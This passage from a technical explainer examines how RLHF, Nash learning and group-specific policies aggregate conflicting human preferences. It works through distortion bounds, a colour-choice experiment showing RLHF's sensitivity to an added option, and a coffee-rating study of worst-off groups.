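| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent users therefore make the guarantees worse, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how much they care.

The proof that no method can do better than D uses a population in which every pair of options splits evenly. For β = 4, one such population has about 41% of users who value a at 1 and everything else at 0, and 59% who value a at 0 and everything else at 0.4. The average utility is 0.41 for a and 0.24 for any other option. A learner can't detect this difference from the data, because a model that gives every option the same score fits them perfectly. If there are many options, the learner can only find a by luck.

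The ratio of the two averages here is 1.7. It approaches the worst case of 2.07 if we reduce the majority's 0.4 towards zero and shrink the minority to keep the choices even. But if we reduce the 0.4 to 0.01, the averages are only 0.020 and 0.010. Because distortion is a ratio rather than a difference, it can be high even when the decision loss is tiny.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy must stay close to π_ref. Take β = 4 again and let 8% of users value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The other 92% value a at 0.25, b at 0 and c at 1. The average utilities are 0.23 for a, 0.08 for b and 0.92 for c. Users prefer b to c in 9.5% of comparisons and a to c in 8.4%. If nearly all comparisons involve c, RLHF therefore gives b a higher score than a. This does no harm if the policy can choose c, which has the highest score. But if π_ref almost never produces c, the policy can in effect only choose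 between a and b. It then chooses b, whose average utility is about a third of a's.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of failure grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, one user in 5,000 is enough to put b above a, and the average utility of a is then 500 times that of b. But the two win rates against c are 0.0245% and 0.0223%, and telling them apart at two standard errors would take nearly four million answers to each question. The example also fails if people compare a with b more than about once for every 21,000 comparisons of a with c, because most users prefer a to b.

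The proof relies on this mismatch between the pairs people compare and the responses the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when π_ref also generates the training pairs, as it often does. If the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any sampling method that gives every pair a nonzero probability, and for any limit on how far the policy can move.

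### How a third colour changes the policy

Without a limit on how far the policy can move, Nash learning finds what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no single option beats on average. If one option, the Condorcet winner, wins a majority against every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with RLHF by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour.

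In one simulation, two in five people preferred red to blue and the other three preferred blue to red. The RLHF policy trained on 2,048 comparisons of these two colours nearly always answered "blue". The simulation then added green, which the first group ranked between red and blue and the second group ranked last. Nobody's preference between red and blue changed, but the RLHF policy now nearly always answered "red". The policy trained to approximate a maximal lottery answered "blue" in both cases.

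The reversal happens because the Bradley–Terry scores depend on each colour's total wins. Red beats green every time and blue 40% of the time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons, while blue wins 60%. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this a violation of IIA, which they use to mean that a group's choice between red and blue should depend only on how people rank those two. The violations that Xu and colleagues study instead concern changes in people's choices from larger menus.

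Whether "red" is the worse answer depends on the developer's aim. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two people in five rank blue last. If each person's first, second and third choices have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. The experiment shows that RLHF can favour an answer that the majority ranks below another because of an option that nobody ranks first, but this may raise average utility.

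In another test, the population's preferences formed a cycle, with a third of people holding each of three rankings of the colours. The maximal-lottery policy answered with each colour about a third of the time. RLHF converged on one colour, green in the reported run, although the preferences didn't favour any colour. Small random differences in the learned scores presumably decided the outcome.

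### When RLHF still follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that such failures are less common in practice because most data sets contain at most one annotator's answer to each comparison, so no pair has a split vote. They prove that under this condition the reward model gives the Condorcet winner the highest score, if there is one, and reproduces the majority's whole ranking when the pairwise results form a consistent order.

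This guarantee covers only the recorded answers, which may differ from the population's preferences. If one randomly chosen person answers each of the three colour comparisons, blue wins both of its comparisons in 36% of data sets, red wins both of its comparisons in 40%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. So the learner can follow the "majority" in the data perfectly and still choose red more often than blue. A large reward model also gives similar responses similar scores, which in effect pools answers from different annotators even if no two of them judged the same pair.

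When the data have several answers per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the colour example, blue then wins both of its comparisons, red wins one and green wins none, so blue gets the highest score. With enough annotators per pair, this corrects the reversal. But it requires more answers, and it discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. A developer interested in average utility therefore loses some of the little information the data contain about how much people care.

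### Different policies for different groups

Other methods do not assume that each response has a single score. Huang and colleagues add a cyclic term to the scores, as described earlier. Nash learning uses no scores, but it still gives everyone the same policy, and a policy that suits the population as a whole may suit some groups badly.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on known facts about the user, such as age or expertise. Their algorithm keeps a separate set of probabilities for each group and combines them for users who belong to several. It guarantees every group the same factor D that Nash learning guarantees the whole population. It does better if the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose.

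They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they treated as utilities and used to simulate one pairwise choice per person in the training data. They compared each policy with the best fixed probabilities for each of six overlapping groups, and limited how far both the policies and the fixed probabilities could move from equal probabilities. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-off group when people always choose the coffee they rated higher. It also includes a second study, in which a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

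| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities for all options | 1.12 | 1.74 |

When choices are perfectly consistent, D is infinite, so the theory provides no guarantee. The measured distortions are still small, which suggests that worst-case populations are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In the coffee study, Nash learning left the worst-off group worse off than a policy that ignored preferences did. In the other study, the policy that ignored preferences did the most harm, partly because it gave a third of its probability to two factually wrong answers.

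To get this improvement, the developer must choose the groups in advance and know each user's group during training and use. Small groups also need more data, because the number of users required for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. That number also grows with the number of possible responses, even when the algorithm chooses its questions well. The coffee example has only four options, but a chatbot can produce an enormous number of responses to one prompt, so it would have to generalise between them. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, though they excluded that part from the evaluation.

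They repeated the tests with several values of β, from 0.5 to perfectly consistent choices. At β = 4, the worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09 with separate probabilities and 1.27 with Nash learning, almost the same as before. These tests vary how consistently people choose while holding their ratings fixed, and they don't include RLHF. Xu and colleagues vary the number of responses per question, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare two colours with three. None of these experiments increases the violation distance step by step and measures how much the optimised policy loses.
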